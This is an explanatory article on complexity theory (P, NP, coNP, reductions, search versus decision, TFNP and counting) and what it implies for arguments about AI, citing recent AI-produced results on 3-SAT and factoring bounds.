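# Complexity classes and what they do and do not imply about AI and superintelligence

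## What are P, NP and the other complexity classes?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. A complexity class is the set of problems that a given kind of machine can solve within a given limit on those resources. The two best known classes are P, roughly the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP, roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class. The question took its modern form in the early 1970s, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling it.

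Writers on artificial intelligence often use this theory in their arguments. Some say it shows that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is impossible or at least weaker than people fear. Others say it shows that humans could safely check such a system's work, or that the system could break any code. Most of these arguments depend on what a class contains and on what makes a problem "hard", and the technical meanings differ from the everyday ones.

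### Problems, instances and running time

A problem, in this theory, is an infinite family of questions of the same form. Take the travelling salesman problem: given a map of cities and a distance budget, is there a round trip that visits every city and stays within the budget? One particular map with one particular budget is an instance of that problem. Because every instance has a yes-or-no answer, this is a decision problem, and theorists define P, NP and most other classes in terms of decision problems. (A problem that asks for the route itself is a search problem.)

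Every instance has a fixed answer, so a program can solve it immediately by printing that answer. A program can also solve any finite set of instances by storing their answers in a table. A theorem that places a problem in a complexity class therefore describes how the work grows across the problem's infinite family of instances, and does not by itself establish how hard any one map is.

What the work grows with is the length of the input, usually written n: the number of symbols it takes to write the instance down. This is easy to get wrong when the input is a number. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) has the example of a number that is the product of two 97-digit primes. The number is unimaginably large, but it is less than 200 digits long, and the length is what counts. Trying every possible divisor in turn would take at least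 10⁹⁶ divisions, so that method is exponential in n, even though the number of divisions never exceeds the number itself. (A better method, running on 80 processors for five months, did find the two primes.)

An algorithm is a precise list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. The usual formal model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Readers don't need the details to follow the theory. Aaronson (2017) points out in *P ?= NP*, a long survey of the field, that anyone who knows a programming language already knows something equivalent. Ordinary digital computers can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the choice among them does not affect which problems count as quick to solve. Most computer scientists and physicists suspect that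 quantum computers, whose class is described below, are an exception.

Theorists measure an algorithm by its worst case, which is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. In a search for a name in an unsorted list, for example, the worst case is having to read the whole list. Theorists simplify the count with big-O notation, which leaves out constant factors and slower-growing terms. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants A and B such that f(n) ≤ A·g(n) + B for every n. An algorithm that takes 3n² + 50n + 7 steps is therefore O(n²), because 3n² + 50n + 7 is never more than 53n² + 7.

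How the number of steps grows with n matters a great deal once n is more than a few dozen. The table shows the number of steps for three growth rates, and how long they take at a billion steps a second.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 (0.1 microseconds) | 2,500 (2.5 microseconds) | 10,000 (10 microseconds) |
| n³ | 1,000 (1 microsecond) | 125,000 (125 microseconds) | 1 million (1 millisecond) |
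| 2ⁿ | 1,024 (1 microsecond) | about 10¹⁵ (13 days) | about 10³⁰ (40 trillion years) |

An algorithm that takes n³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps are about equally fast at n = 10, where they take 1,000 and 1,024 steps. At n = 100, on a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the first takes a millisecond and the second takes nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The gap grows this quickly because adding 1 to n doubles 2ⁿ, while doubling n only multiplies n³ by eight.

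### P and NP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on any input of length n is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n², n³ or even n⁵⁰. P is the class of decision problems for which some polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. Examples include deciding whether a list is in alphabetical order and whether one point on a road map can be reached from another.

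Most of the literature uses 3-SAT as its running example of an NP problem. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) explains it with n on/off switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off ...". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. In the standard vocabulary, the switches are variables, which can be true or false. Each rule is a clause, the whole list is a formula, and a setting that obeys every rule is a satisfying assignment.

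With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings (the bottom right-hand entry in the table), far too many to try. But if someone proposes a setting, we can check whether it works in one pass through the rules. A setting that works is called a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker confirm a yes answer.

NP is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time checking algorithm, which takes an instance and a proposed certificate and meets two conditions. If the instance's answer is yes, the algorithm accepts at least one certificate whose length is at most some fixed power of the instance's length. If the answer is no, it rejects every certificate. The definition doesn't specify how to find a certificate, and it doesn't require one when the answer is no.

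NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The name comes from an older definition that used an imaginary machine. Whenever this machine reaches a fork in its instructions, it can go either way, and it answers yes if any possible sequence of choices leads to a yes. The older definition gives the same class because a list of the right choices serves as a certificate, and because the machine can use its forks to write down any certificate and then check it.

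Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the instance itself, so a problem in NP is not necessarily difficult. Aaronson has often had to correct the belief that it is, and MIT Technology Review reports his correction. The same article describes a problem whose known status changed. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP. In 2002, three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found an algorithm that showed it is also in P. It had always been in P, but nobody had proved it. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is still an open question.

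### Reductions, with one worked case

Most of what theorists know about hard problems is comparative. They can show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A without knowing how much time B needs. They do this with a reduction, a quick way of turning any instance of A into an instance of B that has the same answer. Anyone who has a reduction from A to B and a fast algorithm for B can solve A quickly by translating each instance of A into an instance of B and solving that.

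3-SAT can be reduced to the independent set problem, which looks nothing like it. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by a line. An independent set is a choice of points with no line between any two of them. The independent set problem asks whether a given graph has an independent set of at least k points. For example, if the points are possible party guests and the lines join people who dislike each other, the problem is whether the host can invite at least k guests with no such pair among them.

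Start with a formula of two clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or not-y or z)

The graph has one point for each term in each clause, which makes six points. Lines join the three points of each clause in a triangle, and a line also joins any two points that contradict each other. The contradicting pairs are x in the first clause with not-x in the second, and y with not-y, so the graph has eight lines in total. We set k to the number of clauses, which is 2.

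Suppose the graph has an independent set of two points. The two cannot come from the same triangle, since a line joins every pair there, so there is one from each clause. They cannot contradict each other either. Say they are y from the first clause and not-x from the second. Set y to true and x to false, let z be anything, and both clauses hold. It works in the other direction as well. Any satisfying assignment makes at least one term true in each clause; pick one true term per clause, and the points have no line between them, because two true terms never contradict each other. So the graph has an independent set of two points exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. (This formula is an easy one. There are nine ways to pick one point from each triangle, and seven of them will do.)

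If no assignment satisfies the formula, the graph has no independent set of the required size. For example, the formula "(x) and (not-x)" gives two points joined by a line, so the graph has no independent set of size 2.

The same recipe works for any number of clauses. A formula with m clauses gives a graph with at most 3m points, and the number of lines grows no faster than m². A computer can therefore draw the graph in polynomial time, without first determining whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. A polynomial-time algorithm for independent set would therefore give one for 3-SAT.

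The direction of a reduction is easy to confuse. Reducing 3-SAT to independent set shows that independent set is at least as hard as 3-SAT. To show that a new problem is hard, one takes a problem already thought to be hard and reduces it to the new one. Reducing the new problem to 3-SAT shows only that it is no harder than 3-SAT, which can be true of a very easy problem.

### NP-hard and NP-complete

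A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. NP-complete problems are therefore the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. If even one of them lies outside P, all of them do.

Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved in 1971 that such problems exist by showing that satisfiability is one. Leonid Levin reached an equivalent result independently in the Soviet Union at about the same time. The proof has to cover every NP problem, including those nobody has thought of yet, and it can because they all have a checking algorithm. Aaronson breaks the proof into three steps.

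The proof that 3-SAT is NP-complete begins with a problem that is NP-complete almost by definition. The input is a checking program, an instance, a limit on the length of the certificate and a limit on the number of steps, and the question is whether any certificate within the limits makes the program accept. The next step is to build a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that simulates the program for that many steps, with the bits of the certificate as its inputs. The question is then whether some input makes the circuit output "true". The last step is to turn the circuit into a formula. Each gate gets its own variable, and clauses force that variable to equal the gate's output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, three clauses are enough: (a or not-c), (b or not-c), and (not-a or not-b or c). One more clause requires the circuit's output to be true. No clause needs more than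 three terms, because a gate with at most two inputs and one output relates at most three bits. The version with two terms per clause, 2-SAT, is in P.

Once one problem had been proved NP-complete, a single reduction from it was enough to prove the same of another problem in NP. Richard Karp's 1972 paper "Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems" applied this method to many problems, including the travelling salesman problem, colouring a graph so that no two neighbouring points match, and finding a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total. Karp says in *P Versus NP* that the technique has since shown thousands of problems from mathematics, science, engineering and commerce to be equivalent in this sense. The two-clause example above uses the same technique to reduce 3-SAT to independent set. Independent set is also in NP, since the chosen points are the certificate, so it is NP-complete.

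A problem is "NP-hard" if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, which leaves open how hard those problems are. This is the term people outside the field most often over-read, taking it to mean that the problem has been proved to need exponential time. Nobody has proved even that NP-complete problems need more than polynomial time, since a proof would settle P versus NP, which is still open.

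Until recently there was a respectable conjecture that would have supported something close to the popular reading. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. The new running time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give it, is

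2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so 3-SAT does not need exponential time in the sense of the hypothesis. But the exponent still grows faster than n to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99, so the running time is far above every polynomial. P versus NP is as open as it was before, but 3-SAT, the most studied NP-complete problem, is now a counterexample to the claim that every NP-hard problem takes exponential time.

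Some NP-hard problems provably need exponential time or worse, but the proofs don't rely on NP-hardness. One example is chess on an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves. The halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, is also NP-hard, and no algorithm can solve it.

### coNP, or showing that there is no such route

The definition of NP requires a certificate, a proof that can be checked quickly, only when the answer to a question is yes. In the travelling salesman problem, the question is whether there is a round trip no longer than a given length. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. That tour is a certificate that a trip of 855,597 units or less exists, because anyone with the data can add up the distances.

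If the budget is lowered by one, to 855,596, Helsgaun's tour no longer fits, and the failure of everyone else to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that by June 2003 researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They closed it on 20 May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single processor. Helsgaun's tour stayed the same throughout, and all the work went into ruling out shorter ones.

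coNP is the class of decision problems whose no answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. "Does every round trip exceed the budget?" is in coNP, because a single cheap route is enough to prove the answer no. So is "Does this formula have no satisfying assignment?" Every problem in NP has a mirror image in coNP, with yes and no swapped. (coNP is not the class of problems outside NP, though the name invites that reading.)

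P lies inside both NP and coNP, since an algorithm that quickly decides every instance identifies the no answers as well as the yes answers. Most theorists conjecture that NP and coNP differ, meaning that there is no general way to write a short proof that something does not exist. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, because short proofs of non-existence could in principle always be there and still be infeasible to find.

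A few important problems have certificates for both yes and no answers. Factoring, put as a decision problem, asks whether a number N has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than k. Such a divisor proves a yes, and the complete list of N's prime factors proves a no, because a checker can confirm that each is prime, that they multiply to N, and that all of them exceed k. Factoring is therefore in both NP and coNP, so it cannot be NP-complete unless NP = coNP. Theorists take this as good evidence that it is not NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for it on an ordinary computer either, so it seems to sit between P and the NP-complete problems. Richard Ladner proved that if P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete, though the ones his proof constructs are highly artificial.

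### The neighbouring classes

Four more classes often come up in arguments about what computers can do. One lets the machine use randomness, another lets it use quantum mechanics, and the other two loosen the limit on resources. In the list, "A ⊆ B" means that every problem in A is in B.

- P ⊆ BPP. BPP, or bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time, contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of coin flips, provided that on every instance it is right with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the run and taking a majority vote pushes the chance of error as low as anyone likes. An ordinary algorithm is one that ignores the coins, hence the inclusion.
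- BPP ⊆ BQP. BQP, or bounded-error quantum polynomial time, is the same idea for a quantum computer, which can flip coins and do more besides. Factoring is in BQP.
- NP ⊆ PSPACE and coNP ⊆ PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such a machine can try every certificate in turn, wiping the memory after each. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide who wins from a given position in a board game on an n × n board, if the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial. There is no obvious short certificate for a win, because it would have to include a reply to everything the opponent might do.
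- BQP ⊆ PSPACE. An ordinary machine can simulate a quantum computer by adding up the contributions of all its possible histories one at a time. This may take exponential time, but it needs little memory.
- PSPACE ⊆ EXP. EXP, or exponential time, contains the problems that a machine can solve in 2^p(n) steps, where p is any polynomial. A memory of p(n) bits can be in at most 2^p(n) different states, give or take some bookkeeping. A machine that runs for longer than that must have repeated a state, and it will go round in circles for ever.

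The main chain is therefore P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP. Theorists have proved that P and EXP are different, so at least one of the three steps must lead to a strictly larger class. Nobody knows which, although the usual guess is that all three do.

BPP and BQP are harder to place relative to NP. According to Aaronson, most complexity theorists expect BPP to equal P. Randomness has already proved unnecessary for testing whether a number is prime, since the fast tests of the 1970s used it but the 2002 algorithm did not. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports a common belief that neither BQP nor NP contains the other. If that is right, quantum computers can quickly solve some problems whose answers have no short certificates, but not the NP-complete problems.

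### Why polynomial time?

The convention of calling any polynomial running time fast, even n⁵⁰, goes back to the mid-1960s. In 1965 Alan Cobham argued that some functions are intrinsically harder to compute than others, whatever the machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* presents this idea as the successor to Turing's discovery that some functions are not computable at all. In the same year Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm for pairing off the points of a graph, and proposed polynomial time as the criterion for a feasible method.

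Part of the case for defining "efficient" as polynomial time is mathematical. Programmers build algorithms out of other algorithms, so running one efficient algorithm on the output of another should still count as efficient. If one routine takes n² steps and produces an output of length n², and a second takes the cube of its input length, together they take about n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. If "efficient" meant "at most n²", two efficient routines in a row could make an inefficient one. Polynomials are the smallest family of functions that includes the linear ones and has this property. A polynomial running time also stays polynomial after the slowdown from simulating one machine on another, so we can talk about the difficulty of a problem without specifying the computer.

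Experience also supports treating P as the class of problems that can be solved efficiently. Most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic-time algorithms. When the first polynomial algorithm is slow, someone often lowers the exponent later or finds that the algorithm runs faster in practice than in theory. Most of the problems of interest that appear to be outside P have been slow to solve in practice. Aaronson calls the correlation strong, but says that each half of it holds for "most (but not all)" problems.

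Exceptions are easy to construct. By the convention, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient because it is polynomial, while one that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient because it is exponential. Yet at n = 1,000,000, by these formulas, the polynomial algorithm takes 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps and the exponential one takes about 1.1. The exponential algorithm remains faster until n passes roughly 260 billion.

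The new 3-SAT algorithms are a real example of this. They beat every older method asymptotically, meaning as n grows without limit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines the size at which the advantage begins. For one broad family of versions of the method, which it calls grid algorithms, it estimates no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however one tunes the constants. That number has more than 1,800 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

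The convention leaves out constant factors and small inputs, as well as the difference between the worst case and the usual one. A problem falls outside P if every polynomial-time algorithm for it fails on some instances, even if those instances are rare and nobody ever needs to solve them. The standard definitions also require exact answers, so a route one per cent longer than the best does not count as a solution. Average-case difficulty and approximation have separate theories, each with its own classes and open questions, and a result about P or NP does not carry over to them without further proof.

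## If NP is about yes-or-no questions, what does it say about finding solutions?

An AI agent that plans a journey, lays out a circuit board or writes software has to produce something, not just answer yes or no, so a theory of decision problems may seem not to apply to it. Planning is a good test of whether it does. The decision problem is to determine whether any sequence of at most k actions leads from a given starting point to a given goal, and the search problem is to find such a sequence.

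Finding a plan is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Suppose a program always finds a plan within some time limit if there is one. We can then decide whether a plan exists by running the program until the limit and checking whether it has produced a plan that works. So if the decision problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does the search problem, and a hardness result for the yes-or-no question also applies to an agent that must find the plan.

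(This assumes that a program can test a plan quickly, which fails if the plan is too long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes a few lines to describe and obviously has a solution, but the shortest solution has about 18 billion billion moves. It also fails for tasks with no fixed test of success. NP does not describe a request for a moving poem.)

Conversely, though less obviously, a fast way of deciding whether an NP-complete problem has a solution also helps in finding one. The method is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions, each narrower than the last.

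### Finding a satisfying assignment

Imagine a box that decides 3-SAT. Given any formula, it answers correctly whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, and it gives no reasons. Theorists call such a box an oracle. Take a formula with four variables, w, x, y and z, and six clauses:

(not-w or x or y) and (not-w or x or not-y) and (not-w or not-x or z) and (not-w or not-x or not-z) and (w or not-x or not-y) and (w or y or z)

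Five questions are enough to find an assignment that satisfies it.

| Does the formula have a satisfying assignment... | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. at all? | Yes | There is something to find |
| 2. with w true? | No | Set w to false |
| 3. with w false and x true? | Yes | Set x to true |
| 4. with w false, x true and y true? | No | Set y to false |
| 5. with w false, x true, y false and z true? | Yes | Set z to true |

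Each question is an ordinary instance of 3-SAT. In question 2, setting w to true satisfies the last two clauses, so they drop out. The first four lose their "not-w" and become (x or y), (x or not-y), (not-x or z) and (not-x or not-z). The first two of these force x to be true, and the other two then require z to be both true and false, so the answer is no. Since some assignment works and none with w true does, w must be false, and there is no need for a separate question to check this.

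A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, one at the start and one for each variable. With 100 variables, that is 101 questions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. If the box answers in polynomial time, the whole search takes polynomial time. A problem is self-reducible if answers to its own yes-or-no version lead to a solution in this way. Planning works similarly. For each available action, we can ask whether the goal would still be reachable in k − 1 further steps, then take any action that gets a yes.

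### Finding the shortest tour

The travelling salesman problem needs one more step, because the goal is usually to find the shortest tour, while the decision problem is only whether some tour fits within a given budget. Suppose there are 10 cities, with a road between each pair, and every tour has a whole-number length of at most 1,000.

The first step is to find the length of the shortest tour by repeated halving. The first question is whether there is a tour of length 500 or less. If there is, the next question uses 250, and if not, it uses 750. Each answer halves the range of possible lengths, so about 10 questions are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Suppose the shortest length is 640.

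We can then find a tour of that length by testing each road in turn. Ten cities have 45 roads between them (10 × 9 ÷ 2). For each road, we ask whether there would still be a tour of length 640 if it were closed. We close a road by setting its length to 1,001, which keeps the problem in the same form. If the answer is yes, we leave the road closed; otherwise, we reopen it. After at most 45 questions, the open roads are exactly the ten roads of one shortest tour. This works because we reopen a road only if every remaining tour of length 640 uses it, and closing more roads can only remove tours.

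That makes about 55 questions, compared with 181,440 possible tours. For the 24,978 places in Sweden, it would take 20 questions to find the length and about 312 million to find the tour. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits.

Nobody has such a box, and researchers needed fourteen months to settle one such question on the Swedish map. Self-reducibility shows only that if we could answer the yes-or-no questions quickly, we could also find the route quickly.

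Strictly speaking, only decision problems can be NP-complete, though people often use the term for finding the shortest tour. According to the blog post *Search versus Decision* (2019), this mistake rarely causes trouble because the search and decision versions of an NP-complete problem are essentially equivalent.

### Why this works for every NP-complete problem

We don't need to invent a new series of questions for every NP-complete problem, because a general result covers them all. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) calls it one of the most basic facts in the theory of computation. The result follows from Cook's theorem. Let A be any NP-complete problem, and suppose we have a box that decides A and an instance whose answer is yes. The following steps find a certificate for that instance.

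1. Write the checking algorithm for A as a formula, as in the proof of Cook's theorem. Some of the formula's variables are the bits of the certificate, and an assignment satisfies the formula only if those bits pass the check.
2. Look for a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time.
3. Each question in that search is about satisfiability, and the box decides only A. But A is NP-complete, so satisfiability reduces to it. Translate each question into an instance of A and put that to the box.
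4. Read the certificate off the assignment.

Every step takes polynomial time. If P = NP, then, computers could find certificates quickly as well as decide whether they exist.

The equivalence ignores polynomial factors, and these can matter. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson pointed out in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?* (1985) that the equivalence holds for a machine that works one step at a time but is less clear for fast parallel computation. Question 50 depends on the answers to the first 49, so a thousand processors cannot simply divide the questions among themselves.

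Asking n + 1 questions, each about as long as the original formula, also takes roughly quadratic time, even if the box answers instantly. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar showed that a much faster method is unlikely. If one for satisfiability took only quasi-linear time, meaning n multiplied by a power of log n, computers could solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which is 2 raised to a power of log n. That would be far faster than even the 3-SAT algorithms known in October 2026.

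### Composite numbers and their factors

For problems that are not NP-complete, deciding whether a solution exists can be much easier than finding one. For example, a number is composite if it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, as 15 is of 3 and 5. The decision problem is whether a number N is composite, and a natural search problem is to find a factor of N other than 1 and N.

An old test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime and a is not a multiple of N, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Take N = 15 and a = 2. Dividing 2¹⁴, or 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is composite. The calculation never uses the factors 3 and 5. However, passing the test does not prove that a number is prime, because some composite numbers, such as 561, pass for every a that shares no factor greater than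 1 with them.

*PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena 2004), the Kanpur paper described above, used a stronger version of the theorem. If a and N have no common factor, then N is prime exactly when the coefficients of (X + a)^N and X^N + a leave the same remainders when divided by N. For N = 5 and a = 1, the middle coefficients of (X + 1)⁵ are 5, 10, 10 and 5. All are multiples of 5, so their remainders are 0, matching X⁵ + 1. For N = 6, the middle coefficients are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6. Since 15 and 20 are not multiples of 6, 6 is composite.

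Writing out all the coefficients would take far too long for a 200-digit number, so the algorithm compares only the remainders that the two expressions leave on division by X^r − 1, where r is small. Some composite numbers pass this weaker comparison for a few values of a, but the proof shows that none passes for every value in a modest list, once the algorithm has ruled out small factors and perfect powers. The running time grows roughly as the 7.5th power of the number of digits. When a number fails the comparison, the algorithm reports that it is composite but typically gives no factor.

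By 5 December 2026, nobody had published a polynomial-time method for factoring a number N on an ordinary computer, but the proven bounds on running time had improved. Mathematicians write these bounds as L[α, c], meaning e raised to the power c·(ln N)^α·(ln ln N)^(1−α). This is polynomial in the number of digits when α is 0 and exponential when α is 1. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a bound of L[1/2, 1] for a method that uses randomness. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 Google published a proof of L[1/3, 105] by Cogentic, its system of AI agents. The number field sieve, the leading method in practice, already appeared to achieve α = 1/3, but its analysis depends on unproved assumptions.

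Because the constant 105 is so large, the new guarantee improves on the 1992 one only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits, if we ignore lower-order terms. Standard keys for RSA, a widely used encryption system, use numbers with 617 digits. Factoring one of those with known methods would take longer than the age of the universe, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026).

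A faster factoring method may exist but not be public. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that on 24 November Scott Aaronson mentioned rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but that he later struck the comment out and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say whether factoring was involved.

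The decision version of factoring asks whether N has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than k, and its answers can be used to find the factors. If 91 is composite, its smallest divisor above 1 is at most 9, because 10 × 10 is more than 91. The answer is no for k = 5, yes for k = 7 and no for k = 6, so 7 is a divisor and the other factor is 13. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of digits in N. It is easy to determine whether N is composite, but that answer gives too little information to guide a search.

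### A problem where deciding does not help

For compositeness, changing the certificate also removes the gap. A program can decide whether N is composite without any evidence, so an empty certificate is enough. Bellare and Goldwasser wanted a problem for which no change of certificate would remove the gap. By their definition, search reduces to decision for a problem if it does so for at least one kind of certificate, so to show that it does not, they had to rule out every kind.

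Bellare and Goldwasser proved that NP contains such a problem if EE ≠ NEE. EE is the class of decision problems that a machine can solve in double-exponential time, which is 2^(c·2^k) steps on an input of length k, for some constant c. NEE is the version of NP in which a machine has that much time to check a certificate. The assumption that EE ≠ NEE is unproved, and it implies that P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP would be enough for the theorem is an open problem.

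The proof starts with a problem that is in NEE but not in EE, and pads each k-bit input with zeros to a length of 2^(2^k) bits. A running time that was double-exponential in the old length is polynomial in the new one, so the padded problem is in NP but not in P.

Padding also makes inputs that could get a yes extremely rare. An input of 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits grows to 4, 16, 256 or 65,536 bits, and an input of any other length, or without the right zeros at the end, always gets a no. There are only 30 strings of one to four bits, so only about 30 of all the inputs of up to 65,536 bits could get a yes. In general, the number of inputs up to length m that could get a yes is proportional to log m.

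Now suppose a fast procedure could find certificates for the padded problem by querying a box that decides it. We can run the procedure without the box. When it queries an input that is not a candidate, we answer no, which is always correct. When it queries a candidate, we split the run into two copies and answer yes in one and no in the other. With 30 candidates there are at most 2³⁰ copies, about a billion, which is less than the square of 65,536. In general, the number of copies is polynomial in the input length.

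We then test every certificate the copies produce. If the true answer is yes, the copy that received all the right answers has found a valid certificate, and if it is no, no valid certificate exists. This would decide the problem in polynomial time without the box, which is impossible because the problem is not in P. So no such procedure exists for any kind of certificate.

The theorem's problem is artificial, and it cannot be NP-complete. Bellare and Goldwasser suggest looking for the same kind of gap in a more natural problem, deciding whether a number is a perfect square modulo N. For example, 29 is a square modulo 35, because 8² = 64 leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 35. Every known general method for proving that a number is a square modulo N requires the ability to factor N, and nobody knows whether a box that only decides the question would help factor N.

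### Problems that always have a solution

Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factorisation, so the answer to whether one exists is always yes. TFNP, short for "total function NP", is the class of search problems in which every instance has a solution and a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

The standard example comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player would do better by being the only one to change. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

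Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is probably not NP-hard, though people sometimes say it is. If it were, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Suppose there were a quick way to turn any formula into a game, such that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the formula had a satisfying assignment. A formula without one would also produce a game with an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short certificate that no satisfying assignment exists.

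Theorists therefore compare such problems with one another instead. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class called PPAD, for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". Its basic problem involves points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the points form separate paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or the start of another. An end must exist because a path through finitely many points has to stop. But there may be 2ⁿ points, and the input is only a short program that computes the neighbours of any point, so following the arrows could take exponentially many steps.

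PPAD contains every problem in TFNP that reduces to this one. In the mid-2000s Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium to a given accuracy is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD.

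A small change to the task changes its class. It is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which each player wins at least a given amount.

### The best solution, and the number of solutions

The 55 questions above produced a shortest tour, so finding the best solution takes only polynomially more computation than answering a yes-or-no question. But the tour comes with no evidence that it is the shortest. Checking that no shorter tour exists is a coNP problem, as it was for the Swedish tour, and if NP ≠ coNP, there is in general no short proof of this.

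For this reason, Eurasia Review recommends that buyers of routing software ask for a lower bound with the route, or ask how much the route might still be improved. On the Swedish map, the gap of 69 units was less than 0.01% of the tour's length, which would have been good enough for most deliveries.

Counting solutions is a different task from finding one. The four-variable formula above has four satisfying assignments, and someone who has found one of them still doesn't know how many there are. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. A count also answers the yes-or-no question, since it shows whether the number of solutions is zero. The October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT count satisfying assignments, as Eurasia Review notes, so they solve more than the decision problem.

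Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a firm has n workers and n jobs, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. A polynomial-time algorithm can find an assignment that gives everyone a suitable job, if such an assignment exists. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting all such assignments is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for counting them would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

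The number of ways to assign the workers to jobs is the permanent of a table with a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If both workers can do both jobs, the permanent is 1 + 1 = 2, because there are two ways to assign them. The determinant is ad − bc, which here is 0. For larger tables, both are sums of the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign.

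Those signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so a program can clear out everything below the diagonal and then multiply the diagonal entries together. For a 20-by-20 table that takes a few thousand steps, whereas the full sum has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The same row operation generally changes the permanent, so the shortcut fails. (The proof in November 2026 that VP differs from VNP concerns the cost of computing such sums algebraically, and finding a single assignment or tour doesn't require them.)

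An approximate count is much easier. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time algorithm that uses randomness to estimate the permanent of any table without negative entries to within whatever percentage the user chooses.

### Which version does a hardness result cover?

"Route planning is NP-hard" could refer to several tasks. The table lists known results for six of them, on maps where a road joins every pair of cities.

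| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Find any round trip | Trivial, since the cities can come in any order |
| Decide whether some round trip fits the budget | NP-complete |
| Find a round trip that fits the budget, if there is one | Equivalent to deciding, up to polynomial factors |
| Find the shortest round trip | Also equivalent to deciding, up to polynomial factors |
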